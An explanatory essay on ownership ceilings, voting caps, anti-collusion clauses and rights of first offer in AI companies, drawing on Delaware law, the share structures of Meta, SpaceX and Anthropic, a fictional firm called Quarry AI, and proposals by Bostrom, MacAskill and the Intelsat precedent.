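# Ownership caps, voting limits and anti-collusion clauses in a shareholder-owned AI company

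## How shares give control of a company

Limits on shareholder control are rules, usually in a company's founding document, that keep any one owner from deciding alone what the company does. An ownership ceiling bars a holder from owning more than a stated percentage of the stock. A voting cap limits the votes one holder may cast, however many shares it owns. An anti-collusion clause counts holders who vote by agreement as a single holder, or cancels their votes. A right of first offer requires a holder who wants to sell to approach the existing holders, or the company, before seeking an outside buyer.

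A company that builds AI, or that owns the data centres AI runs on, could adopt all four. The AI companies that have sold shares to the public have mostly done the opposite, using share structures that concentrate votes among their founders. Whether limits could hold in such a company depends first on how shares give their owners power over the business.

### From shares to management

A share is a unit of ownership that normally carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors and vote directly on only a few fundamental matters, such as a merger. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The chief executive runs the company with the managers below. Controlling a company therefore means having the power to choose its board and, through the board, to decide what the company does.

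In board elections, each seat usually goes to the candidate with the most votes, so a shareholder with 51% of the votes cast can fill every seat. A bare majority is therefore worth much more than a stake slightly below it.

Several documents set the rules about votes. The charter, which the founders file with the state, ranks highest, as Petrucci explains in *The Contractual Limits of Control* (2025). It sets out the company's purpose, the classes of shares and the rights of each class. American courts treat it as a contract that binds everyone who buys a share, whether or not they have read it. The bylaws rank below the charter and set procedures, such as how the company calls a meeting, how a holder nominates a director and how many votes must be present for a decision to count.

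Private shareholder agreements bind only those who sign them. Two investors may promise to vote for each other's board candidates, or a company may promise an early backer a veto over large decisions. Research that Petrucci cites found such contractual control rights in more than a quarter of companies whose insiders already had extra votes. A 2024 Delaware statute provides that a corporation may make contracts with its stockholders. Delaware has long been the most popular state for American companies to incorporate in, so its law matters far beyond its borders. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, a paper for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, objects that the 2024 change lets venture capital firms and other large early investors second-guess boards and in effect control them. A rule that counts only votes will not cover power granted by contract.

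### Shares with unequal votes

Delaware law gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Petrucci notes that this default has never been mandatory, and that an older common-law rule gave each shareholder one vote, however many shares they held. In companies with dual-class shares, the founders keep a class with several votes per share, often ten, and the public buys a class with one.

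If the founders hold a fraction *x* of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founders cast 10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*) of the votes. They have a majority once *x* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9.1% of the stock. With 20% of the stock, they cast 71% of the votes. Some companies also issue shares with no votes, which lets them raise money without diluting anyone's voting power.

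Petrucci reports that companies with more than one class of shares make up as much as 30% of initial public offerings (IPOs, the first sales of a company's shares to the public) in the United States, and more than half of their market value. Supporters argue that the structure shields founders with a long-term plan from short-term market pressure, and that some founders would never take their companies public without it. Critics fear entrenchment, where shareholders cannot in practice remove managers. Petrucci read 325 charters of such companies and found that many also restrict the power they create, for example with "sunset" clauses that end the unequal votes on a set date or after a set event. Petrucci therefore argues that critics who examine one clause at a time may overstate the danger. That is a reason to read the whole charter, but it gives little reassurance when the charter contains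 few limits.

### Control with less than half the votes

A minority of the stock can be enough to control a company, even without extra votes. Quarry AI, a fictional company, has a single class of shares and 100 votes in all. Its founder holds 30% of the shares, a cloud supplier holds 15%, a state investment fund holds 10%, and 45 small holders have 1% each.

Low turnout makes it easier for the founder to win. If everyone votes, the founder needs 21 votes from others. If only 15 of the small holders vote, the total falls to 70, the founder's 30 votes become 43% of those cast, and the support of six of those 15 is enough for a majority. To outvote the founder, the supplier and the fund would have to agree with each other and win over 11 of the 15.

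A minority holder's degree of control also affects its legal duties. Delaware courts hold controlling shareholders, but not ordinary ones, to fiduciary duties, which require them to put the interests of the company and its other owners before their own. In litigation over his pay at the carmaker Tesla, Elon Musk counted as a controlling shareholder with only 22% of the voting stock. Delaware's lawmakers responded in 2025 by providing that a shareholder with less than one-third of the voting stock cannot count as controlling through stock ownership alone. Quarry's founder holds 30%, which is below that threshold.

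Jonathon Zytnick, a law professor at Georgetown, criticises that line in a 2026 study, which he summarises in *Shareholder Voting Power* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He applied a measure from political science to the ownership records of American public companies. The measure is the proportion of possible coalitions among the other holders in which the largest shareholder's votes would decide the result. Of the largest shareholders with 25 to 30% of their company's stock, about two-thirds were decisive in more than 80% of coalitions, and nearly a third in more than 99%. Some holders with only about 20% of the stock were also decisive in more than 99% of coalitions.

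Scattered ownership explains much of this. Among shareholders with 25 to 30% of a company's stock, the median one held more than the next four holders combined, so opponents would have needed many allies. Individual investors are harder to recruit because they vote less often than institutions and are less likely to change sides in a contest. The size of the largest stake explained only about half of the variation in voting power between companies. When Zytnick added the concentration of the other large stakes, the model explained 84%.

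Quarry is a small example of this effect. The founder decides the outcome whenever the other 47 holders cast between 21 and 50 yes votes. If each of them is as likely to vote yes as no, this happens about 88% of the time. If the supplier's and the fund's stakes were split among 25 more small holders, the founder would still have 30% but would decide the outcome more than 99% of the time.

These figures are calculated as if shareholders voted at random. In practice, large institutions can reach the same view and form a bloc that looks improbable in a count of coalitions. Zytnick also leaves open whether a fixed threshold is worse than the older case-by-case inquiry, and measures only votes, although control can also come from contracts or power over management. The finding about thresholds holds despite these reservations, and it makes an ownership ceiling difficult to draft. A ceiling low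 enough to prevent control where shareholdings are scattered may be needlessly strict where several large holders can check one another.

With the limit set at 10%, the four rules would change Quarry in different ways:

- An ownership ceiling would leave the founder with 20 percentage points of excess shares and the supplier with five, which the charter would strip of votes or force them to sell.
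- A voting cap would let the founder keep the whole 30% and the dividends on it, but cast only 10 votes, as many as the supplier or the fund.
- An anti-collusion clause would count the founder and the supplier as one holder if they agreed how to vote, so that the pair would share a single allowance of 10 votes or lose their votes altogether.
- A right of first offer would oblige the fund, if it wanted to sell its 10%, to offer the shares to the other holders or to Quarry before it sought an outside buyer.

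### Who holds the votes at the main AI companies

The founders of Meta and SpaceX have enough votes to win shareholder votes regardless of turnout. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controlled about 61% of its votes in November 2026, mainly through Class B shares with extra votes, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. In October, Meta had announced a plan to give its shareholders one new non-voting Class C share for every share they held. The plan would have let Zuckerberg sell up to half of his stake over time and keep his voting control.

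Meta defends the plan as a way to pay for AI. Its own forecasts suggest it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for that purpose. Shareholders have filed ten lawsuits against the plan, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme*, and accuse the directors of breaching their duties. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that Meta has agreed not to issue the shares before or during a trial that begins on 19 April 2027. Meta dropped a similar plan in 2017, when it also faced a legal challenge.

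SpaceX became a large AI developer in 2026 when Musk merged his AI company xAI into it. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document filed on 20 May before its stock market debut in June, SpaceX offered the public Class A shares, which have one vote each, compared with ten for Class B shares. At the time, Musk held about 94% of the Class B shares and roughly 85% of all votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. Other shareholders also have little recourse to the courts. SpaceX bars suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, as Texas law permits, and an arbitration clause rules out class actions.

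Tesla went public with one vote per share, and Musk has had to campaign for his position there. In July 2025 he told investors that he wanted enough influence to steer the company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, by contrast, nobody can remove him without his own votes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders hold one special Class F share through an entity called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Holders of the ordinary Class A shares together have the remaining 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of independent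 trustees, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three seats and most other questions that go to shareholders.

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Founders with ten-vote shares, by contrast, lose voting power whenever their company issues new stock to others. Anthropic's founders have a far smaller economic stake, roughly a tenth of the company at the offer price. The prospectus credits them with a total of about 1.7 billion Class A shares on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, whose figures include options and some voting proxies.

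Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can direct the 50.1% share and none controls it alone, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as everyone else's. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of successive drafts of the prospectus, describes this rule. Anthropic added the founder share after the first draft but before the public could buy stock, and set no date for it to expire.

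Amazon and Google show how an investor can own a large stake in a company without controlling it. Each has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but thezvi reports that both receive Class N shares, which carry no vote on ordinary matters. Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

OpenAI was still a private company in late October 2026. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. It then delayed the listing while it sought $30 billion of private money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). A confidential filing keeps the prospectus out of public view, so outsiders can't read a share-by-share account of OpenAI's votes as they can for SpaceX and Anthropic.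 Any percentage for OpenAI therefore deserves more caution than the figures for the other companies. A nonprofit parent held the control rights under an earlier structure, which OpenAI has since reorganised.

### Why control of an AI company may matter more

Some writers argue that concentrated control is more dangerous in an AI company than elsewhere because its decisions affect so many people who own no shares and have no vote. The investor group Open MIC makes this case in *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026). It says that protection from investors let social media founders make harmful decisions unchecked, and it warns against AI under "founder kings". Renta adds that other checks are also weakening, because states have made it harder for shareholders to sue and members of Congress have suggested exempting AI from federal oversight for years. Both are advocates,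 and they assert the link between share structure and social harm more than they demonstrate it. Anthropic agrees that the stakes are high, having warned that AI could cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But it draws the opposite conclusion, that its founders need protection from investor pressure. Much of the disagreement is about whether to fear the person in control more than the shareholders who might otherwise remove that person.

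Gad Weiss of New York University doubts that formal control is decisive in either case. In an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), he argues that investors and large technology firms can influence an AI start-up whatever their voting rights, because it depends on them for money, data and computing power. At Quarry, the cloud supplier could lose all 15 of its votes and still threaten to switch off the servers.

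## Proposals to limit control of an AI company

Few writers on AI have proposed limits on how many shares one shareholder may own or vote. The most detailed proposals limit countries instead, to prevent any one state from controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a person can. Their numbers are still relevant to a company charter, because a government that buys stock is a shareholder and each proposal sets how closely votes should follow money.

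### Open global investment

The proposal closest to an ordinary company is Bostrom's (2025) *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and investors all over the world could buy their shares. Bostrom regards today's arrangements as a rough version of this model. He offers it for comparison with other plans and does not claim strong conviction.

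In his main example, a single American corporation called AGI Corp lists on the stock market and spreads its first shares widely among private individuals, sovereign wealth funds and, ideally, charities whose mission is to benefit humanity. The American government keeps the power to stop unsafe products but promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign holders to sell.

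Bostrom expects wide shareholding to protect the company as well as share out its profits. Powerful people who own the stock have a reason to oppose any attempt to seize the company, and rival countries can invest in the project instead of racing against it. He also argues that the model is fairer than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone holds the same amount, to 1, where one person holds everything. He estimates that the coefficient for global stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. For a project owned by the United States alone, it would be about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

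That comparison favors the model. It uses the distribution of stock ownership in general, but founders and early backers may hold a large part of any one AI company. It also measures wealth, which is a poor guide to influence when some shares have many more votes than others.

Bostrom would let foreign governments and their citizens buy shares, including those of rival powers, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any single country. He gives this figure only as an example and does not derive it. Unlike a ceiling on individual holders, this limit would require the company to add up the shares of everyone from one country. The company would therefore need to know the nationality of each beneficial owner, the party that decides how to vote or sell a share. The limit also appears to apply only to foreigners. If the fictional Quarry AI and its founder were American, the founder could keep the whole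 30% stake. Three foreign countries at the limit could together hold 60% of a company.

American officials can already impose tighter limits than those in Bostrom's model for national security reasons. Bostrom notes that they can block a foreign purchase of a controlling stake or even a large minority stake. They can also cap foreign ownership at a set percentage or restrict foreign investors' votes. His model would therefore require the government to relax these powers, at least for AI companies that it came to treat like defence contractors.

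### Share classes with up to 1,000 votes

AGI Corp might have three classes of stock, all with a claim on its profits. Class A shares would have one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000, numbers that Bostrom gives only as illustrations. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but the company might reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give Class C shares to "key parties" as founder shares. The United States could also use the right to buy Class C shares in negotiations, for example to win other countries' support for restrictions on chip exports.

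Unequal votes could spread control if many holders with different interests received the Class C shares. They could also concentrate it far more than the ten-vote shares at Meta and SpaceX do. If AGI Corp had 80 Class A shares, 19 Class B shares and one Class C share, the holder of the Class C share would own 1% of the stock and cast 1,000 of the 1,270 votes, or 79%. A country that bought 20 Class A shares would reach the 20% ownership limit with only 1.6% of the votes. An ownership limit in such a company would do little to prevent control unless the charter also limited votes.

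Bostrom wants both profits and votes to spread widely, but he also suggests that multiple share classes could let founders keep a large degree of control as new investors arrive. He lists the loss of founder control and exposure to activist investors among the reasons some leading AI companies were still private when he wrote. When SpaceX and Anthropic went public, multiple share classes let their founders keep much of the control even as ownership widened.

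A second device in the paper, a listed holding company or fund that owns a large part of an AI company that stays private, could have a similar effect. The public would share in the profits, but the fund's managers would normally cast the votes. Wei Dai, a commenter on the paper, says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round through a smaller version of this arrangement, in which the money would have gone through a separate investment vehicle whose manager held the votes. Dai adds that such vehicles sometimes pass the votes on to their investors.

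Large fund managers already collect votes in this way across the stock market. Bostrom cites 2017 research which estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about 25% of the votes in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He compares these fund managers to elected politicians, who also exercise power on behalf of many people. The analogy is loose, because people usually buy an index fund for its returns rather than for how its managers vote.

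### Founders' windfalls and self-serving insiders

The forum LessWrong republished the paper in August 2025, and Bostrom answered critics in the comments. Dai objected that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for the founders and early investors of AI companies. He believes that these people have made a catastrophe for humanity more likely, and he thought it wrong that the paper did not address whether they should profit.

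In reply, Bostrom asked why AI should have a different standard from the rest of the economy, where financial rewards have little to do with anyone's effect on such risks. He favours a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who invested time or money under the existing rules, and suggests moral praise or blame as a better response to what they did. Governments could still tax the largest gains, he says, for example with an extra 10% marginal rate on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP. A rate close to 100% would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with his model.

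A tax on gains would not change who holds the votes. Another commenter thought the model could work only if the company heavily diluted or redistributed existing holders' shares, so that voting rights did not concentrate among a few early stakeholders. The same commenter wanted regulators to make sure that most of the investment went into safety research. Diluting or redistributing shares conflicts with Bostrom's presumption against confiscation if the founders already own their stakes. The conflict is much smaller if the charter includes the limits from the beginning, because everyone who buys a share then knows the terms.

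The other main objection came from a critic who argued that the people with the most power to direct a corporation often benefit disproportionately from it, even when thousands of people own the shares. The benefit need not be financial. For example, the critic accused xAI of biasing its chatbot Grok towards the Republican Party to influence users, and imagined developers building a superintelligence to favour themselves over everyone else, including their own shareholders.

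Bostrom accepted that "tunnelling", the diversion of a company's value to insiders, is always a concern. But government officials, heads of university departments and executives of charities also misuse their positions, so he thinks the objection counts against his model only if the problem is worse in companies. The critic suggested comparing measures of corruption in the private and public sectors. Bostrom doubted that the academic literature would settle much, and thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the people likely to lead each kind of project. He added that under his model either the company or the host government could stop a dangerous project, whereas only the government could stop a government project.

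This is a reasonable answer for someone choosing between a company and a government project. It is less useful to someone already writing a company's charter, who needs to know what would restrain the managers. Restraining them may become harder as ownership spreads, because each shareholder has less reason to watch them.

Another critic feared that the model would outlast its purpose. Bostrom intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which society may need to rethink how it governs itself. By then, a company that had become the most powerful in history might be able to block any reform that threatened its owners.

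### Intelsat's weighted votes

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar describe how governments shared control of a valuable technology under rules with exact thresholds. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned a global satellite network. The United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Members invested capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system in its first years.

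A member's votes depended on how much it used the network. At first the founders estimated usage from international telephone traffic, of which the United States had the most. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which added American calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes.

New members could receive no more than 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion as new members joined. According to Forethought, this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. One of the published figures may be slightly off, since reducing the United States' 60.1% share by 17% gives 49.9%. The cap was clearly meant to preserve the United States' majority however many members joined.

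For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the total vote on top of its own majority. The other founders had 39.9% between them, so it had to win over nearly a third of their votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European state had to agree.

The founders also prevented Europe from blocking the organisation indefinitely. If members had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell from 12.5% to 8.5%, which Canada, Japan and Australia together could meet exactly. The United States could therefore veto any decision but needed other members' support to pass important ones. Europe could delay decisions on these matters but could not stop them without help. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously, so the thresholds probably mattered more in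 bargaining than in formal votes.

Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. They linked votes to usage of the network but capped the share of the United States, the largest member, at 40% regardless of its usage. COMSAT also lost management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979. The agreements set up an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside the bodies with weighted votes.

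The United States had accepted this outcome in advance. In 1964 it promised to renegotiate later in return for a quick agreement and control over early choices, above all the type of satellite. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought points out that a country that expected its lead in AI to grow might refuse a similar exchange. Similarly, founders who mainly want to control the early decisions may accept a voting cap that takes effect after some years, but those who expect their most important decisions to come later may have more reason to resist one.

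Votes by usage would be harder to apply in a company. Intelsat's members were states that had signed an agreement, so a member could not easily disguise its share by dividing it among nominees, as an owner of traded stock can. Usage can also be manipulated, as suggested by the inclusion of calls to Hawaii, which was convenient but undisputed. An AI company that based votes on usage would give most power to its largest customers.

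Companies have occasionally belonged to their users. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, cites the payment network Visa. Bank of America turned its credit card business into a separate company owned by the smaller banks that used it, because Visa's founder, Dee Hock, believed the system would not work under a single owner. Shared ownership helped both Visa and the satellite network Intelsat to spread, but Visa later passed to investors, and Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001 under pressure from competitors.

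### A project with a 52% American share

MacAskill applied the Intelsat model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would set up a joint project as its founding members and hire one or more companies to do the technical work. Members would agree to stop training the most advanced AI models outside the project without its approval.

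Ownership of the project would determine the votes:

- The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them.
- Countries that kept to the project's rules would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half according to population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies and individuals would receive no votes.

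Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill argues that this is needed to get the United States to participate and to allow quick decisions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what limits to set on the values it learns. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree, and any four of the others could block a decision.

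MacAskill says that the United States would have 52% of the votes, but that is true only if all the other equity votes too. If companies and individuals bought the entire 23%, and the project counted only equity with voting rights, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. The second condition, the founding members' agreement, would then be the only remaining check, but the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. A charter that combines voting and non-voting stock needs to specify which shares count towards each threshold, or a supermajority requirement may not protect anyone.

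MacAskill and Bostrom disagree most sharply about private investors. MacAskill would let them share in the profits but reserve the votes for governments, because he thinks this makes the project more legitimate. Bostrom wants individuals and companies to be owners, because rich and influential investors would resist if the host government tried to seize the project. Both suggest adding technical safeguards to the voting rules to hold a powerful state to its promises. These safeguards would let other countries shut down data centres, and MacAskill would also encrypt the models so that two-thirds of the founders had to agree before anyone could use them.

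### Votes that grow more slowly than shares

A suggestion from an online forum more closely addresses the problem of a single large shareholder. Its author worried that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could together form a large enough shareholder majority to override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The author proposed giving each shareholder votes in proportion to the square root or the logarithm of its shares. With the square root, a holder with 100 times as many shares as another would have only ten times as many votes. This would shift influence from large investors to employees and former employees, who the author hoped would give more weight to safety while still caring about profit.

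The author saw this weakness too. Amazon or Google could split a stake among many small shell companies and recover the votes it had lost. To prevent this, shares might lose their votes whenever the original owner transferred them, which would also discourage an activist from gradually buying up stock. The author recognised that this could cause trouble if Anthropic went public, as it has since done. On a stock exchange, ordinary trading would remove votes from more and more shares until the few holders who had never sold controlled the company. Amazon and Google are also less of a concern for now, because their Class N shares normally carry no vote.

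### Limits that appoint a guardian

Other proposals give a trusted body power over shareholders without limiting the size of their stakes. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends that AI companies consider a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation veto specific breaches of the company's mission, or a trust that owns the company permanently for a stated purpose. It also cites the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks, which gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. However, the project warns that employees who stand to gain large sums may not act in the public interest.

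In February 2025, a consortium led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Chief executive Sam Altman and the directors discussed special voting rights that would have let the nonprofit board overrule major investors, according to a Financial Times report cited by TechCentral. They had made no firm decision at the time.

This kind of guardian can stop a hostile buyer however large the buyer's stake is, but someone must choose and supervise the guardian. In Bostrom's view, a golden share held by a government could amount to soft nationalisation.

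### The four rules together

No published proposal for an AI company appears to combine an ownership ceiling, a voting cap, an anti-collusion clause and a right of first offer. The combination draws on separate sources, and the AI proposals supply only parts of it.

| Rule | Open global investment | Intelsat | MacAskill's 2026 project | Square-root weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership ceiling | Perhaps 20% for any one foreign country | None stated | Fixed allocations, with 52% for the United States | None |
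| Voting cap | None; shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes | 17% for all new members together under the interim agreements; 40% for the United States from 1973 | No votes for companies or individuals; no cap on countries | Votes rise more slowly than shares |
| Anti-collusion clause | None stated | None stated | None stated | None, though the author foresaw the use of shell companies |
| Right of first offer | None stated | None stated | None stated | None; shares might lose their votes on transfer |
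| Extra approval for major decisions | None stated for shareholders | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% on some matters after 60 days, until 1973 | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | None added |

The two rules missing from every column would conflict with some of these plans. A right of first offer favours existing holders over newcomers, whereas Bostrom wants a company that anyone in the world can join. An anti-collusion clause would prevent the cooperation MacAskill relies on, since he hopes the smaller countries will bargain with the United States as a coalition. In a company, too, a clause that stops two large investors from joining forces could stop 20 small ones from uniting against a dominant founder. The drafter would have to decide whether to exempt alliances below a certain size.

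## Ownership ceilings

The percentage is the easiest part of an ownership ceiling to write. The charter must also define whose shares count towards the ceiling, how the company will learn that a holder has exceeded it, and what happens to the excess shares.

Section 202 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* expressly lets a company limit how much of its stock "any person or group of persons" may own. The limit can be in the charter, in the bylaws, or in a contract among shareholders or between shareholders and the company, so a company can cap one large investor by agreement without capping everyone. The limit also binds later owners, including heirs and trustees, if the company has printed it conspicuously on the share certificates or, for shares without certificates, stated it in a notice to holders. Otherwise the company can enforce it only against people who actually knew about it.

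### Setting the threshold

With a lower ceiling, more holders must cooperate to control the company. If all shareholders vote, a majority requires at least four holders under a 15% limit and six under a 10% limit. Low turnout weakens both limits. If the owners of only 60% of the shares vote, two holders with 15% each cast half of the votes.

Whether an owner exceeds a cap also depends on whether the cap applies to shares or votes. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of its stock, so they would meet a 15% limit on shares, but their Class F share would put them over a 15% limit on votes.

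Section 203 of the same Delaware law, which restricts takeovers, measures its own 15% threshold in votes. It is weaker than a ceiling because a holder who crosses it keeps the shares and the votes. For three years, though, the company cannot merge with that holder or sell it a tenth or more of the company's assets, unless the directors approved the deal or the share purchase before the holder crossed the threshold, or the directors and two-thirds of the other voting stock approve the deal afterwards. The ban also does not apply if a single transaction takes the holder past 15% and up to at least 85% of the voting stock. A buyer could therefore win control of the board and still be unable to merge with the company. The rule covers companies that are listed on a national exchange or have more than 2,000 registered holders, and a company can opt out. Its detailed definition of an owner is its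 most useful part for anyone drafting a ceiling.

### Whose shares count

A holder could defeat a 15% limit by splitting 30% between two companies it owns, so a ceiling has to add together the holdings of connected parties. Section 203 counts the shares of a holder's affiliates, meaning companies that control the holder, that the holder controls, or that have the same parent. It also counts the shares of the holder's associates:

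- a company or partnership in which the holder is a director, officer or partner, or owns at least 20% of any class of voting stock
- a trust that the holder runs as trustee, or in which it has at least a 20% beneficial interest
- a spouse or relative who lives at the same address.

These definitions use strict cutoffs. If Quarry AI's cloud supplier, which holds 15 of the 100 shares, also owns 20% of a start-up that has bought two, those two shares count towards the supplier's total. If it owns only 19% of the start-up, they don't count, unless the supplier controls the start-up in some other way or has an agreement with it about the shares. Shares held by the founder's daughter count towards the founder's total only while she lives at home.

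Governments raise a similar difficulty because two funds from the same country count together only if someone has the power to direct both. Section 203 presumes that power when someone owns 20% of an entity's voting stock. Bostrom suggests a much broader limit, on each foreign country's combined holdings.

Anyone with an agreed right to vote a share also counts as its owner. An index fund manager would probably have to combine the shares of all the funds on whose behalf it votes. On the figures Bostrom cites, the three largest managers average roughly 8% of the votes each in large American companies, so they would usually fit under a 15% ceiling but not a 5% one.

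Section 203 makes an exception for revocable proxies, which are cancellable permissions to vote on a shareholder's behalf, if the person seeking them asked ten or more people. Without this exception, a shareholder who campaigned for votes against the board could breach the ceiling by collecting enough proxies. The section does add together the holdings of independent shareholders who have an understanding about how to vote, as an anti-collusion clause does.

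### How the company finds out

The company's shareholder register often names a broker or custodian bank instead of the beneficial owner. If the company is listed, public filings identify some of these owners, but the filings are easy to misread.

Toby Neugebauer is a co-founder and the largest shareholder of Fermi, a Texas company that is building power plants and data centres for AI. In November 2025 he and two connected entities reported their holdings in *Schedule 13G*, a form for large shareholders. Neugebauer's holding was 139.0 million shares, or 24% of the 575 million he used as the total. His holding includes 94.4 million shares held by a family trust and 44.7 million held by an investment company. Neugebauer (2026), in *Toby Neugebauer and His Family Believe Generosity is the Solution*, repeats all three figures. Adding them together counts the shares of the trust and the investment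 company twice, which gives 278 million shares, or 48%.

Fermi's founders have also disagreed about how much stock one of them has left. Neugebauer (2026), in *Fermi's Shareholders, the Markets and Texas Voters Have Rejected Rick Perry*, says the company's IPO filings credited Griffin Perry, the son of fellow co-founder and former Texas governor Rick Perry, with 128.2 million shares. Griffin Perry's company, Caddis, now reports 52.3 million. Neugebauer says he asked Caddis to confirm its ownership under oath and received no signed reply, and that he does not know whether it has sold shares or borrowed against them. The Texas Tribune's *Rick Perry loses reelection to board of Fermi* (2026) puts Griffin Perry's stake at about 60 million shares, just under 10% of the company.

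If a company's largest shareholder cannot find out what a fellow founder's family owns, a charter should not rely on outsiders to report breaches. It can instead require large holders to declare all their interests on request, and suspend their votes until they do. Suspension will matter most to holders who want to vote soon, and is less likely to expose someone who is quietly building a stake with no immediate plan to vote.

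### What happens to the excess shares

The harshest remedy is to treat the purchase as void. A buyer who acquires shares in breach of a valid restriction receives no legal or equitable title to them, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 202*, a teaching note on the statute. This remedy suits a private company, which can refuse to register the sale. On a stock exchange, a holder may pass the ceiling and reach 16% through thousands of small purchases from strangers. Undoing the last of those purchases would disrupt trades by people who could not have known about the breach.

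Stripping the excess shares of their votes is easier. The holder keeps the dividends, and the shares regain their votes when sold to someone below the limit. Section 202 covers ownership and transfers but not votes, so this remedy depends on the charter's separate power to decide how many votes each share carries. Removing votes also reduces the total. If Quarry adopted a 15% ceiling and cancelled the votes on 15 of the founder's shares, the founder would have 15 of the remaining 85 votes, or 17.6%. To prevent anyone from casting more than 15%, the charter has to apply the limit to the votes that remain after the removal.

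A forced sale leaves less room for dispute about who owns the shares. Section 202 permits a clause that requires a holder to sell its excess shares, or that transfers them automatically, to the company, other shareholders or anyone else. The charter must set a price and a deadline. If the deadline is short, buyers know the holder has to sell and will offer less, but a long deadline lets the holder keep voting the excess shares throughout the contest in which they pose a threat. One solution is to suspend the votes on those shares immediately and allow a year for the sale.

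The same power allows excess shares to be transferred automatically to a trust. A trustee sells them to buyers who are below the limit and pays the former holder under a formula in the charter. Someone has to decide how the trustee votes until the sale. If Quarry's directors appoint the trustee and the trustee votes as they wish, the directors control 15 votes, as many as the supplier has, even though the clause was meant to disperse control. The trustee could instead abstain or divide the votes in the same proportion as everyone else's, as Anthropic requires for its Class F votes when the founders cannot agree.

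A company can also redeem the excess shares, which means buying them back whether or not the holder agrees. If the company cancels those shares, everyone else's percentage rises. If Quarry redeemed 15 of the founder's 30 shares, 85 would remain, and the founder and the supplier would each hold 17.6%. The supplier would breach the ceiling without buying anything. To bring both down to 15%, Quarry would have to redeem about 18.2 of the founder's 30 shares and 3.2 of the supplier's.

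Section 203 makes sensible exceptions for accidental breaches of this kind. If the company's actions alone push a holder past 15%, the holder does not count as having crossed the threshold until it acquires more stock. Someone who crosses by mistake can also escape the merger ban by selling enough shares to fall below 15% as soon as practicable. An ownership ceiling without similar exceptions would let directors put a shareholder in breach by arranging a buyback.

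### A founder who already holds 30%

The timing of a ceiling matters more than its percentage. Under section 202, a restriction binds shares issued before its adoption only if their holders are parties to an agreement imposing it or voted for it. If Quarry writes a 15% ceiling into its charter before it issues any stock, the founder cannot lawfully reach 30%. If it adds the ceiling later, the founder can vote against the change and keep the whole stake, even if the other 70 votes pass it.

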